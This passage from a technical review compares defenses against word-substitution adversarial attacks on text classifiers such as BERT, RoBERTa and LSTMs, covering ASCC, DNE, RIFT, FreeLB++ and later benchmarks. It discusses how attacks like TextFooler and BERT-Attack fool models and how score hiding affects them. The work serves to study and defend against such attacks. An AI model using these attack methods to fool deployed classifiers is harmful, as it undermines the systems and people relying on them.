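for two words a and b. Bringing the words ten times closer lowers the limit by the same factor, provided that K stays the same. Ordinary training could raise K and magnify the remaining difference, but it has little reason to do so unless that difference helps to predict the labels.

This resembles a soft version of giving all synonyms the same code, which makes the distance between them exactly zero. Robust vectors leave some distance, so each word can keep part of its own meaning, but they do not provide the guarantee that a shared code does.

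Dong and colleagues also found that vectors trained with one kind of network improved the robustness of others. A developer could therefore run the computationally demanding training once and reuse the embedding table. Transfer to a different task is harder to predict. Training on film reviews can safely merge two words that express the same opinion, but a news classifier may need to distinguish them.

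### Comparing ASCC with DNE

Dong and colleagues mention DNE as related work but leave it out of their main table of results. The closest available comparison is between the two papers' own LSTMs on IMDB, using the DNE preprint by Zhou and colleagues:

| Model | Clean | PWWS | Genetic with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ASCC paper | 88.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| ASCC | 82.5% | 77.1% | 79.0% |
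| Undefended, DNE preprint | 89.8% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| DNE | 88.2% | 82.3% | 80.5% |

The undefended models have similar scores, which suggests that the attacks were about equally strong. DNE is ahead in all three columns. Its 1.5-point lead under Genetic could be chance, since each paper's result comes from 1,000 attacked examples and the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points. Its 5.2-point lead under PWWS is less likely to be chance. DNE's higher clean accuracy also matters if most inputs are expected to be ordinary text.

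Ranking the methods by the attack's success rate instead of accuracy puts ASCC ahead of DNE. If the clean and attacked figures come from comparable examples, the Genetic attack changed about 4% of ASCC's correct predictions and 9% of DNE's. ASCC's predictions are more consistent, as its KL term encourages, but more of them are wrong before the attack.

The setups also differ in ways that favor DNE. DNE averages 16 predictions, while ASCC makes one. In the ablation on a CNN, using a single random draw lowered DNE's accuracy under filtered Genetic by 7.0 points, more than its lead over ASCC under this attack. But a single draw still randomizes the input, whereas ASCC classifies the actual words, so the ablation does not show how DNE's network would perform without randomization. Separating the effects of training and averaging would require testing both networks with the same prediction method.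 The later benchmark by Li and colleagues compares defenses under common attack settings.

### What changes with BERT

ASCC needs only a gradient with respect to the input embeddings, so it can also train BERT, for which interval bounds are too loose. The hull is built from BERT's token embeddings. BERT adds a vector to each embedding for its position in the text. This vector is the same for every substitute at that position, so it shifts the hull without changing its shape.

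Beyond the input, each layer mixes information from different positions, so the internal representation of "dull" depends on the rest of the sentence, and a blend of two words at the input does not produce a blend of their representations in later layers. BERT's pretraining also includes no blended inputs, so the model has to learn to handle them from the labeled data for the new task.

BERT adds a further difficulty because its tokenizer splits words outside its vocabulary into smaller pieces, each with its own embedding. If "dull" is one piece and a substitute is two, the substitute has no single embedding to serve as a corner of the hull, and a weighted average of one vector and a sequence of two is undefined. Replacing the word would also shift the position of every token after it.

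A defender could drop substitutes that BERT splits into several pieces, but training would then ignore replacements that an attacker can make. Averaging the pieces would give a single vector, but BERT never receives that vector when it processes the real substitute. Padding shorter words with empty positions would keep the pieces separate, but BERT was not pretrained on that input format. Each choice changes how well the corners of the hull represent actual texts.

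Dong and colleagues don't explain how they handled subword pieces in their BERT experiment. In a follow-up paper, *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Dong, Lin and colleagues split the text into words at spaces and punctuation and then applied the model's own tokenizer. For RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT with a different pretraining procedure, they changed the tokenizer to output exactly one token per word. They describe no such change for BERT.

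Using one token per word makes the hull well defined, but the defended model is then no longer the standard RoBERTa and may lose information about uncommon words. The loss seems small for ordinary reviews, since the undefended RoBERTa still had a clean accuracy of 94.9% on IMDB. It could matter more for robustness if an uncommon synonym loses the part that carries its meaning. An attack on the standard tokenizer might then behave differently from one on the modified tokenizer.

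In the original ASCC experiment, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, nearly tripling its errors. Although BERT was more accurate than the LSTM on clean reviews before adversarial training, the defended BERT was less accurate than the defended LSTM, by 5.0 points on clean reviews and 8.8 points under Genetic.

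### Keeping what pretraining taught

Dong, Lin and colleagues attribute part of this loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier while adapting to a new task. Dong and Luu, both members of this team, were also two of ASCC's four authors. The team measured how far BERT's parameters moved from their pretrained values during adversarial fine-tuning on IMDB. The distance kept growing throughout, and the final distance was larger when they gave the KL term more weight.

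The paper gives two reasons why adversarial fine-tuning should make forgetting worse. It trains on inputs unlike anything in the pretraining text, and it usually needs several times as many training steps. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because a model can change its parameters without losing useful knowledge. The paper treats distance between parameters as an imperfect measure of forgetting.

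Their remedy, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and rewards the new model for preserving information from it. Let S be the features that the new model extracts from a text, T the features from the frozen copy, and Y the label. The goal is to maximize the mutual information between S and the pair (Y, T), which splits into two parts:

$$I(S;Y,T)=I(S;Y)+I(S;T\mid Y)$$

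The first part measures how well the new features predict the label. The second measures how much they reveal about the pretrained features among texts with the same label. Neither can be computed directly, so RIFT optimizes a substitute for each.

For the label, it uses the same kind of objective as ASCC: an ordinary loss on the original text plus a KL term on a mixed text from the hull. The search for the mixed text maximizes the KL divergence from the original prediction without using the correct label. This avoids label leaking, in which the perturbation gives away the label and the classifier learns to exploit it.

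For the pretrained features, RIFT sets the new model a matching task. It takes N texts with the same label and asks which pretrained feature belongs to each mixed text. If ŝᵢ is the new model's feature for the mixed version of text i, and tᵢ is the frozen model's feature for the original version, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{f(\hat s_i,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(\hat s_i,t_j)}}$$

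The function f passes the two features through small networks and measures the angle between the results. The loss is low when each mixed text is more similar to its own original than to the others. The frozen model receives only original texts, because a mixture may lie far outside the model's training data.

Restricting the comparison to texts with the same label is important. If the N texts had different labels, the task would push all of them apart, while classification needs texts with the same label to stay together. The restriction raised accuracy under the Genetic attack from 76.1% to 77.2% on IMDB with BERT, and from 76.6% to 77.5% on SNLI.

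The main experiments use ASCC, adapted to fine-tuning, as the baseline. The accompanying code, *RIFT NeurIPS2021*, builds partly on code from Jia and colleagues and from PWWS. As in the ASCC paper, only the Genetic attack uses the language-model filter.

| Dataset and model | Training | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | Ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| | ASCC | 74.6% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
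| | RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 94.9% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| | ASCC | 80.1% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| | RIFT | 84.2% | 73.5% | 66.3% |
| SNLI, BERT | Ordinary | 89.2% | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| | ASCC | 79.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
| | RIFT | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 91.3% | 43.4% | 20.4% |
| | ASCC | 87.1% | 82.6% | 79.9% |
| | RIFT | 87.9% | 83.5% | 81.1% |

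One clean accuracy figure is doubtful. ASCC with BERT on IMDB appears to be more accurate under attack (74.8%) than on clean reviews (74.6%), which is impossible if both figures come from the same model and examples. Elsewhere, the paper gives a clean accuracy of 78.1% for what should be the same configuration. If that is right, RIFT improved clean accuracy here by only 0.2 points, not 3.7.

RIFT's accuracy under attack was higher than ASCC's in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Each difference is small for a test on 1,000 examples, but because all eight favor RIFT, chance is unlikely to explain them all. Dong, Lin and colleagues chose the matching task's weight that gave the best robust accuracy, which may slightly inflate RIFT's results. On BERT, however, RIFT was more accurate than ASCC under both attacks at every nonzero weight they report.

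Two simpler ways to limit forgetting keep the parameters close to their pretrained values, which is evidently less useful than preserving the features those values produce. Penalizing distance from the pretrained parameters lowered accuracy under the Genetic attack in all four settings. Mixout, which randomly resets parameters to their pretrained values during training, helped by at most 0.7 points.

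Even so, forgetting seems to explain only a small part of the damage, unless RIFT leaves much of the forgetting in place. BERT trained with RIFT was still 14.8 points less accurate on clean IMDB reviews than ordinary BERT. It was also still less accurate than the ASCC paper's LSTM, on clean reviews and under both attacks. RoBERTa with RIFT overtook that LSTM on clean reviews but was 5.5 points worse under Genetic and 10.8 points worse under PWWS. None of these experiments shows that a large pretrained model makes a hull defense more robust on long reviews.

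Small differences between the two papers' results should not carry much weight. Undefended BERT was 16.4% accurate on IMDB under the Genetic attack in the ASCC paper and 38.1% in the follow-up, although the attack is nominally the same. Differences in training or text processing may be responsible. For example, the follow-up limits reviews to 300 tokens and chooses when to stop training each model based on its robust accuracy.

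DNE's results for BERT on SNLI suggest that training on a hull does not have to lower clean accuracy as much as ASCC did, at least on short texts. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points in the DNE preprint, while in the follow-up's experiments it fell by 9.8 points with ASCC and 8.7 with RIFT. These drops are easier to compare than accuracy under attack, because the undefended models in the two papers were almost equally accurate on clean text. DNE scored higher than ASCC under Genetic and slightly lower under PWWS, but the undefended BERT in the DNE preprint was also much harder to fool, so the attack results do not give a clear ranking.

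## Testing against an attacker with a different synonym list

Most published results for DNE and ASCC come from tests in which the attacker uses only synonyms that the defender trained on. Real attackers can choose their own synonyms. In their 2021 benchmark, *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues removed the defender's advantage by giving the attacker and the defenders different synonym lists. They applied ten existing defenses and a new one of their own to BERT and ran the same attacks on every model.

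### The lists and the limits

Defenders that needed synonyms took them from plain GloVe vectors, while the attacker took them from counter-fitted vectors, but the lists still overlapped. According to a footnote, 69.7% of the words in the defenders' lists also appear in the attacker's vocabulary, and for these words the attacker's lists contain 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

Protection depends on how much of the attacker's list the defender covers, which was probably much less than 73%. If the defenders kept eight neighbors per word, as in the original papers, about six of them (73%) would also be on the attacker's list. The attacker could consider up to 50 candidates per word, so those six would be only 12% of a full list.

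Li and colleagues also limited the attacker in three other ways:

- The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News article and 10% of those in an IMDB review. At the average lengths of 44 and 208 words, this allows about 13 and 21 changes.
- The altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, measured by the cosine between sentence vectors from a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder.
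- The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words.

They chose lists of 50 candidate words after attacking an undefended BERT with lists of 10 to 70. Longer lists lowered its accuracy, but going beyond 50 words lowered it very little further.

The three attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack generates its own candidates, so its mismatch is between GloVe and BERT. Li and colleagues left out the Genetic attack because it was slow and did poorly within the query limit. The benchmark therefore has no results for one of the two main attacks in the original DNE and ASCC experiments.

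### Results with unmatched synonyms

The table shows clean accuracy on the full test sets and accuracy under attack on 1,000 random test inputs. FreeLB and FreeLB++ are adversarial training methods that don't use synonyms. RanMASK hides random words in many copies of a text and combines the predictions.

| Defense | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
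|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
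| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Both hull methods made BERT more robust, but under TextFooler on AG News they raised accuracy only nine or ten points above the undefended model's. Data augmentation added twice as much, but it had the advantage of training on examples from a particular attack, which requires the defender to know the attack in advance.

DNE did better than ASCC overall. Under TextFooler, they were level on AG News, but DNE led by 8.6 points on IMDB. DNE was also ahead under BERT-Attack on both datasets. ASCC led only under TextBugger on AG News, by 37.0% to 28.2%. ASCC also had the lowest clean accuracy on IMDB of all the methods tested, with about 54% more errors than undefended BERT.

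FreeLB++ was far ahead of every other defense under TextFooler, and it slightly improved clean accuracy. But under BERT-Attack, it did no better than DNE on AG News and 7.7 points worse than RanMASK. On IMDB, it beat SAFER by only 1.4 points under BERT-Attack, which could easily be chance with 1,000 reviews, though Li and colleagues describe its IMDB lead as large under every attack.

### How FreeLB++ works

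FreeLB++ adds a vector δ to a text's embeddings, moves δ step by step in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the classifier to give the correct label anyway. The original FreeLB updates δ as follows:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and α is the step size. The operator Π pulls δ back into a ball of radius ε whenever a step takes it outside. FreeLB++ uses no synonym list, and it leaves out Π, so it has no fixed norm bound. Its search region is still finite, because t steps of length α can move δ by at most tα. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

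They also varied the radius for FreeLB on AG News:

| Radius ε | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| No limit | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

A radius of 1 has the same effect as no limit, presumably because the search never reaches that far. Enlarging the region raised accuracy under TextFooler by 15.3 points but did not help under BERT-Attack. With PGD-K, a related method, removing a radius limit of 0.01 raised accuracy from 21.8% to 45.2% under TextFooler and from 31.5% to 45.3% under BERT-Attack.

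These results are hard to reconcile with the argument that the region should fit the synonyms as closely as possible. FreeLB++ searches in every direction from the original text, without information about where the synonyms lie. Dong and colleagues had found that a ball performed far worse than a hull, but they used an LSTM, the same synonyms for attack and defense, and radii no larger than 1. For BERT attacked by TextFooler, a sufficiently long search in all directions seems to work better than a hull around eight neighbors.

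The points that FreeLB++ trains on do not have to resemble real substitutions. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran FreeLB++'s search on a news item for about 30 steps. When they converted the result back into words, "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" had become "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors". Their step size of 5 was large, so the example may exaggerate what happens in ordinary training. But they also found, as Li and colleagues had, that training with too many steps makes the model less robust. In the benchmark, FreeLB++'s accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps and then fell.

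### Giving the defenders the attacker's list

To find out how much the mismatch mattered, Li and colleagues retrained three defenses on AG News with the attacker's synonyms.

| Defense | Clean, own list | Clean, attacker's list | TextFooler, own list | TextFooler, attacker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 93.9% | 93.4% | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 91.4% | 28.2% | 39.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 93.8% | 31.8% | 46.6% |

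Under TextFooler, DNE was 25.8 points more accurate than undefended BERT when it used the attacker's synonym list, but only 9.6 points more accurate without it. ASCC's improvement was 19.9 points with the list and 9.1 without it. The list therefore accounted for 16.2 points of DNE's improvement and 10.8 points of ASCC's, more than half in each case.

Even so, DNE with the attacker's list was 6.6 points less accurate than FreeLB++ without any list, and ASCC was 12.5 points less accurate. Li and colleagues attribute the hull methods' poor results mainly to the mismatch between synonym lists. The mismatch explains much of their weakness but not the whole gap to FreeLB++. The matched results also allow a fairer comparison with data augmentation, because all three defenses then use some information about the attack. DNE was 6.3 points more accurate than augmentation, which scored 38.6%, and ASCC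 was about as accurate as augmentation.

The Synonym Encoding Method, which merges synonyms into shared codes, appears to depend even more on the source of the substitutes. *RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested it with BERT on AG News. Under TextFooler, which takes its candidates from counter-fitted vectors, as the encoding does, it raised accuracy from 39.0% with no defense to 65.7%. Under BERT-Attack, it lowered accuracy from 38.8% with no defense to 24.6%.

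The overlap between two synonym lists does not reliably predict how well a defense will transfer from one to the other. With GloVe synonyms, DNE added 15.2 points to BERT's accuracy on AG News under BERT-Attack but only 9.6 under TextFooler.

### Averaging predictions or counting votes

Some defenses classify many random versions of a text and combine the results. Li and colleagues first averaged the logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, over 100 versions for AG News and 16 for IMDB. They then tried majority voting, where each version's predicted label counts as one vote and the output is each label's share of the votes.

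| Defense on AG News | TextFooler, averaged logits | TextFooler, voting |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 5% of words | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 90% of words | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting more than doubled SAFER's accuracy without retraining the network. Li and colleagues attribute this to voting giving the attacker less information. TextFooler keeps a replacement if it lowers the score for the correct label. Suppose a replacement lowers the average probability from 93% to 85%, but all 100 versions still vote for the correct label. An attacker who sees the average learns that the replacement helped, while one who sees the votes gets 100% before and after the replacement and may drop a word that would have helped in combination with others.

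Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that the literature had no effective way to attack a voting ensemble. When an attack fails, a text that fools the classifier may still exist, so a high score under voting partly reflects how hard the search is. They therefore recommend averaging logits when the goal is to show that a defense works.

Hard-label attacks need only the predicted label, not the scores. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares eight of them on BERT, each with a budget of 100 queries. On SNLI, their success rates ranged from 22.1% to 25.8%. These results show that hiding the scores does not by itself stop an attack, even with very few queries, though they aren't for a voting ensemble.

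The finding matters for DNE because it also combines random predictions. DNE takes a weighted average rather than a vote, so small changes in confidence still affect its output, but noise can obscure them. If the probability from a single random draw has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 16 draws still has one of 2.5 points. An attacker who tries each replacement once could easily miss one that lowers the true average by a single point, or keep a useless one because noise lowered the measured probability.

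The query counts in the benchmark are consistent with this. Under TextFooler on IMDB, DNE and FreeLB had almost the same accuracy, 28.0% and 29.4%, but the attack used 1,223 queries per review against DNE and 605 against FreeLB. An attacker could reduce the noise in DNE's outputs by submitting each text several times and averaging the results, though this would take more queries. DNE's accuracy may therefore be higher under an ordinary greedy attack than under one designed for random outputs. This concern doesn't apply to ASCC, which gives the same output every time for a given text.

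A single deterministic classifier can also give an attacker uninformative scores if it is extremely confident in every prediction. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, call this an "illusion of robustness", a term from earlier work on badly calibrated models. Accuracy under a score-based attack is easier to interpret if the scores respond to small changes in the text.

### How fair the test was

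Xiaoqing Zheng, Kai-Wei Chang and Cho-Jui Hsieh worked on both the benchmark and DNE, so they presumably knew how to run DNE properly and had little reason to make it look bad. But the benchmark paper also proposes FreeLB++, and its authors had an interest in that method doing well. They chose the number of steps for FreeLB++ separately for each dataset, but took the settings of the existing defenses from the original papers. For DNE and ASCC, those settings came largely from experiments with smaller networks, so further tuning for BERT might have improved both defenses.

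The benchmark also differs from the original experiments in too many ways to attribute the lower scores to the synonym lists alone. It uses BERT, while most of the original results were for LSTMs and CNNs. Its attacks are different too, and they use 50 candidates per word instead of eight. Even with the attacker's list, DNE's 44.9% is about half of what its preprint reported for an LSTM on the same dataset under the Genetic attack.

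Plain GloVe vectors place antonyms close together, so the defenders' lists were probably worse than the attacker's, as well as different. On AG News, both hull methods still had slightly higher clean accuracy with GloVe synonyms than with counter-fitted ones. Replacing "expensive" with "cheaper" rarely changes the topic of a news article, but a classifier trained to treat antonyms alike could lose the distinction it needs to tell whether a film review is positive or negative. Li and colleagues tried the attacker's list only on AG News, so their results do not show how much of the hull methods' weakness on IMDB comes from poor synonyms.

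A cleaner test would give the defender the best public synonym list and let the attacker use a different good one, such as WordNet. The BERT-Attack results come closest to this on the attacker's side, but in those tests, too, the defenders had to train on plain GloVe.

### May a defender assume the list?

Li and colleagues consider training with the attacker's synonyms unrealistic because nobody can restrict which words an attacker uses. They recommend that future papers assume the defender has no access to the attacker's synonym list. Wang and Lin agree and add that preparing synonyms in advance makes DNE and ASCC less adaptable to different attacks.

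Dong and colleagues start instead from a set of "allowed substitutions" and require the hull to contain all of them. On this view, the list defines the task by specifying which substitutions a classifier should ignore. If an attacker replaces "dull" with "lively", the correct label may change, and the classifier's prediction should then change too.

Attackers also usually take their synonyms from public sources, such as GloVe, counter-fitted vectors and WordNet, so a defender can prepare for several at once. Combining them would make the hulls larger, though, so the classifier would train on more points that no attacker can submit. BERT's suggestions are harder to prepare for because they depend on the sentence.

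Li and colleagues are right about deployment, because the operator of a spam filter needs to know what happens when a spammer uses an unexpected word, and accuracy with matched synonyms doesn't measure that. However, their attacks are a poor guide to the correct label in some of these cases. Chiang and Lee found that very few of the top candidates from counter-fitted vectors were synonyms according to WordNet, so a list of 50 probably includes many words that a careful defender would deliberately leave out. The similarity limit of 0.84 removes some of them but does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

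Matched tests are more informative about the hull itself, because they show whether training on weighted averages protects against the words at the corners. The benchmark's matched results are therefore stronger evidence against DNE and ASCC than its mismatched ones. Both methods were given the attacker's synonyms and still did worse under TextFooler than a defense that used no synonyms.

### DNE and ASCC in later experiments

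*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) used the same attack limits with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model. Its figures for DNE and ASCC differ from those of Li and colleagues, so Nguyen and Luu apparently trained the models themselves. Luu also co-wrote the ASCC paper, so a bias against ASCC is unlikely.

Their own defense, TMD, learns what the embeddings of natural texts look like and moves each new text's embedding toward the closest natural one before classifying it. These are the accuracies under TextFooler:

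| Model and dataset | Undefended | ASCC | DNE | SAFER | TMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 27.9% | 31.4% | 33.6% | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| BERT, IMDB | 2.3% | 12.4% | 23.0% | 39.1% | 44.2% |
| BERT, Yelp | 10.5% | 15.7% | 31.2% | 25.8% | 40.9% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 34.5% | 41.0% | 46.5% | 41.9% | 54.0% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 1.0% | 13.5% | 26.9% | 47.1% | 66.8% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 20.1% | 8.6% | 64.0% | 67.9% | 70.9% |
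| XLNet, AG News | 28.0% | 33.4% | 38.4% | 32.1% | 54.2% |
| XLNet, IMDB | 2.3% | 11.1% | 33.2% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| XLNet, Yelp | 14.0% | 24.2% | 53.0% | 36.7% | 64.8% |

DNE was still more accurate than ASCC in all 27 comparisons, counting those with PWWS and BERT-Attack. ASCC was less accurate than the undefended model in five of them, including all three attacks on RoBERTa with Yelp reviews. This happened to DNE once, under PWWS with BERT on AG News.

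Whether DNE beats SAFER depends on the model. On IMDB, SAFER was 16.1 points ahead with BERT, but DNE was 16.5 points ahead with XLNet. Both methods randomize the input, so neither has an obvious advantage from confusing the attacker. A hull is apparently not always better than random replacement with real words.

Nguyen and Luu did not test FreeLB++, so their experiments neither confirm nor contradict its lead over DNE. The main text of their paper doesn't specify which synonym lists the baselines used. If DNE and ASCC had the attacker's list, their low scores are even stronger evidence against hull defenses than those in the 2021 benchmark.

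### Whether FreeLB++ kept its lead

Several later papers compare FreeLB++ with newer defenses. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *[MASK] Insertion for anti-adversarial attacks*, reran FreeLB++ and five other methods using the released code. Their own defense, MI4D, inserts blank placeholder tokens at the start of each text. Wang and colleagues' RMLM randomly corrupts the input and uses BERT to repair it before classification. SemRoDe trains on altered texts and penalizes differences between the model's internal features for original and altered texts. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler. SemRoDe was trained on examples from another attack, PWWS, to keep TextFooler out of its training data.

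| Paper | Model and dataset | Undefended | FreeLB++ | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMLM | BERT, AG News | 39.0% | 63.7% | 81.0% |
| RMLM | BERT, IMDB | 1.8% | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| MI4D | RoBERTa, AG News | 15.8% | 58.7% | 66.7% |
| MI4D | RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.5% | 36.3% | 56.2% |
| SemRoDe | BERT, MR | 13.8% | 16.4% | 38.2% |
| SemRoDe | RoBERTa, MR | 12.0% | 20.0% | 55.4% |

FreeLB++ consistently helped on AG News and IMDB, but much less on MR, a set of short film-review excerpts. On MR, a BERT model trained with FreeLB++ had 3.8% accuracy under TextBugger, lower than the undefended model's 5.8%. Training with FreeLB++ also took nearly 13 times as long as ordinary BERT training in Formento and colleagues' experiments. So despite its success in the 2021 benchmark, training in all directions is not a dependable replacement for a hull.

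Each of these papers proposes the method that it reports as beating FreeLB++, just as Li and colleagues proposed FreeLB++. RMLM's results need the same caution as those for voting, because Wang and colleagues designed RMLM partly to confuse attackers with unpredictable scores.

None of the three papers tested DNE or ASCC, although all three cite ASCC and at least one also cites DNE. More recent comparisons have also left them out. Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark covers six datasets and four pretrained models but focuses on defenses that need no synonym list and work with any network. Its seven baselines include FreeLB but neither hull method. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, BERT trained with FreeLB was only 8.6% accurate under TextFooler, compared with 6.6% for undefended BERT. Accuracy was 41.6% with a method that changes how confident the model becomes during training.

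That result is weaker evidence against FreeLB++ than it may seem. Wang and Lin used five steps with a learning rate of 0.03 and a starting perturbation of length 0.05. If each step has a length of 0.03, the search moves at most 0.2 from the original embeddings and never reaches its limit of 1. In that case, the method was effectively FreeLB++ with five steps instead of the 10 or 30 that Li and colleagues used.

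In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare their method with 16 others, including FreeLB++ but again neither DNE nor ASCC. They copied most of the baseline figures from the original papers and reran only MI4D. Copied figures can be misleading when the attack settings differ. For FreeLB++ with BERT on AG News under TextFooler, Li and colleagues report 51.5% accuracy and the RMLM paper reports 63.7%. But undefended BERT was also 19.9 points more accurate in the RMLM experiments.

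## Testing whether the gradient search finds the right points

During training, DNE and ASCC follow the loss gradient through the hull instead of running real attacks, on the assumption that the gradient leads to points resembling the substitutions an attacker would choose. One way to test this assumption is to replace the gradient with a different guide and see whether the classifier becomes less robust. Another is to attack a hull-trained model with a gradient search that evaluates only real texts.

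### Moving toward rare words instead of up the gradient

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, kept the hull but changed how the search moves through it. They had noticed that attacks tend to replace common wording with rarer wording. To measure this, they count how often each n-gram, a run of n consecutive words, occurs in the training set. The n-gram frequency of a text with L words is the average of these counts:

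$$\Phi_n(x)=\frac{1}{L-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-n+1}\phi(g_i)$$

Here gᵢ is the i-th n-gram in the text and φ(gᵢ) is its count. A substitution that lowers Φₙ is an n-gram frequency descent. In one example from the paper, "stunning" replaces "impressed". The new word is more common (22 occurrences against 6), but the two word pairs it forms never occur in the training set, while the original pairs occurred once and four times. The change is therefore an ascent for single words and a descent for word pairs.

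Lu and colleagues ran six attacks on three kinds of classifier. Single-word frequency fell in 91.3% of the altered texts and word-pair frequency in 93.5%. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a random substitution lowers these frequencies, since almost any replacement breaks up a familiar phrase. In a more informative second experiment, classifiers were less accurate on random substitutions that lowered the frequency than on those that raised it.

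In training, the new rule changes the weight of substitute j by

$$\Delta w_j=-\alpha\,\frac{c_j}{\|c\|_2}$$

where α is the step size. For single words, cⱼ is the count of the substitute itself. For word pairs, it is the count of the pair it forms with the previous word plus the count of the pair it forms with the next word.

Suppose a review contains "is dull and", and the search starts with equal weights on "dull", "boring" and "dreary". With invented counts, a step size of 1 and updates to the logarithms of the weights, as in DNE, one step gives:

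| Word | Count of both pairs | Divided by ‖c‖ | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 100 | 0.316 | 33% | 35% |
| boring | 300 | 0.949 | 33% | 18% |
| dreary | 3 | 0.009 | 33% | 47% |

The mixture moves toward "dreary" because the word pairs "is dreary" and "dreary and" are rare. The update uses neither the label nor the classifier's output. Training adds the mixed texts to the counts, so a rare substitute becomes less rare when training uses it often, and the search then moves toward other substitutes.

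### Results without a loss gradient

Lu and colleagues say they follow DNE's implementation. Like DNE's, their procedure starts from random weights and trains on every point the search visits, so their gradient baseline represents DNE rather than ASCC. They do not say whether they kept DNE's two-hop neighbors or its averaging at test time.

The table shows average accuracy under PWWS, TextFooler and LocalSearch, a slower attack that looks for the most harmful change at each step.

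| Dataset | Guide for the search | CNN | LSTM | BERT | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Undefended | 3.4% | 3.8% | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| | Loss gradient | 70.4% | 72.0% | 62.3% | 68.2% |
| | Word frequency | 69.9% | 67.9% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| | Word-pair frequency | 70.9% | 70.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% |
| AG News | Undefended | 54.6% | 58.6% | 64.0% | 59.1% |
| | Loss gradient | 84.7% | 88.2% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
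| | Word frequency | 83.1% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| | Word-pair frequency | 84.5% | 87.2% | 84.7% | 85.5% |

Word-pair frequency did about as well as the gradient. Its 1.1-point lead on IMDB comes entirely from BERT, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so neither method is clearly better. The two CNNs reached similar accuracy under attack on IMDB in different ways. The one trained with word pairs was more accurate on clean text (87.6%, compared with 83.8% for the one trained with gradients), but PWWS changed more of its correct predictions (about 20%, compared with 16%).

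A defender can therefore get most of the benefit of hull training without a loss gradient. This may be because classifiers handle rare wording badly, which makes rarity a good substitute for the gradient. Lu and colleagues found that gradient training also makes rare n-grams more common in the training texts, so the two searches seem to favor some of the same words. Alternatively, the direction of the search may matter little as long as training covers the hull. Searching in random directions would help separate these explanations, but Lu and colleagues did not try it.

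They did find some evidence that direction matters in an experiment with real words. They added altered AG News articles to the training data and measured accuracy under the PWWS attack. Choosing substitutions that lowered the frequency of word pairs worked best, and the benefit declined for longer n-grams. Almost any substitution lowers the frequency of a long n-gram, so choosing words by this rule is close to choosing them at random.

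The attacks may also have been too weak to reveal a difference between the searches. In the ablation by Zhou and colleagues, removing the gradient search lowered a CNN's accuracy by 34.6 points under the unfiltered Genetic attack but by only 7.8 points under PWWS. Lu and colleagues did not use the Genetic attack to test their defenses.

### Replicating hull training

The gradient baseline is also a partial replication of DNE by a group that shares no authors with the DNE or ASCC papers. All the defenses use the same substitution set, and the attacks apparently use it too. Under these conditions, hull training raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the LocalSearch attack from 3.5% to 58.5%.

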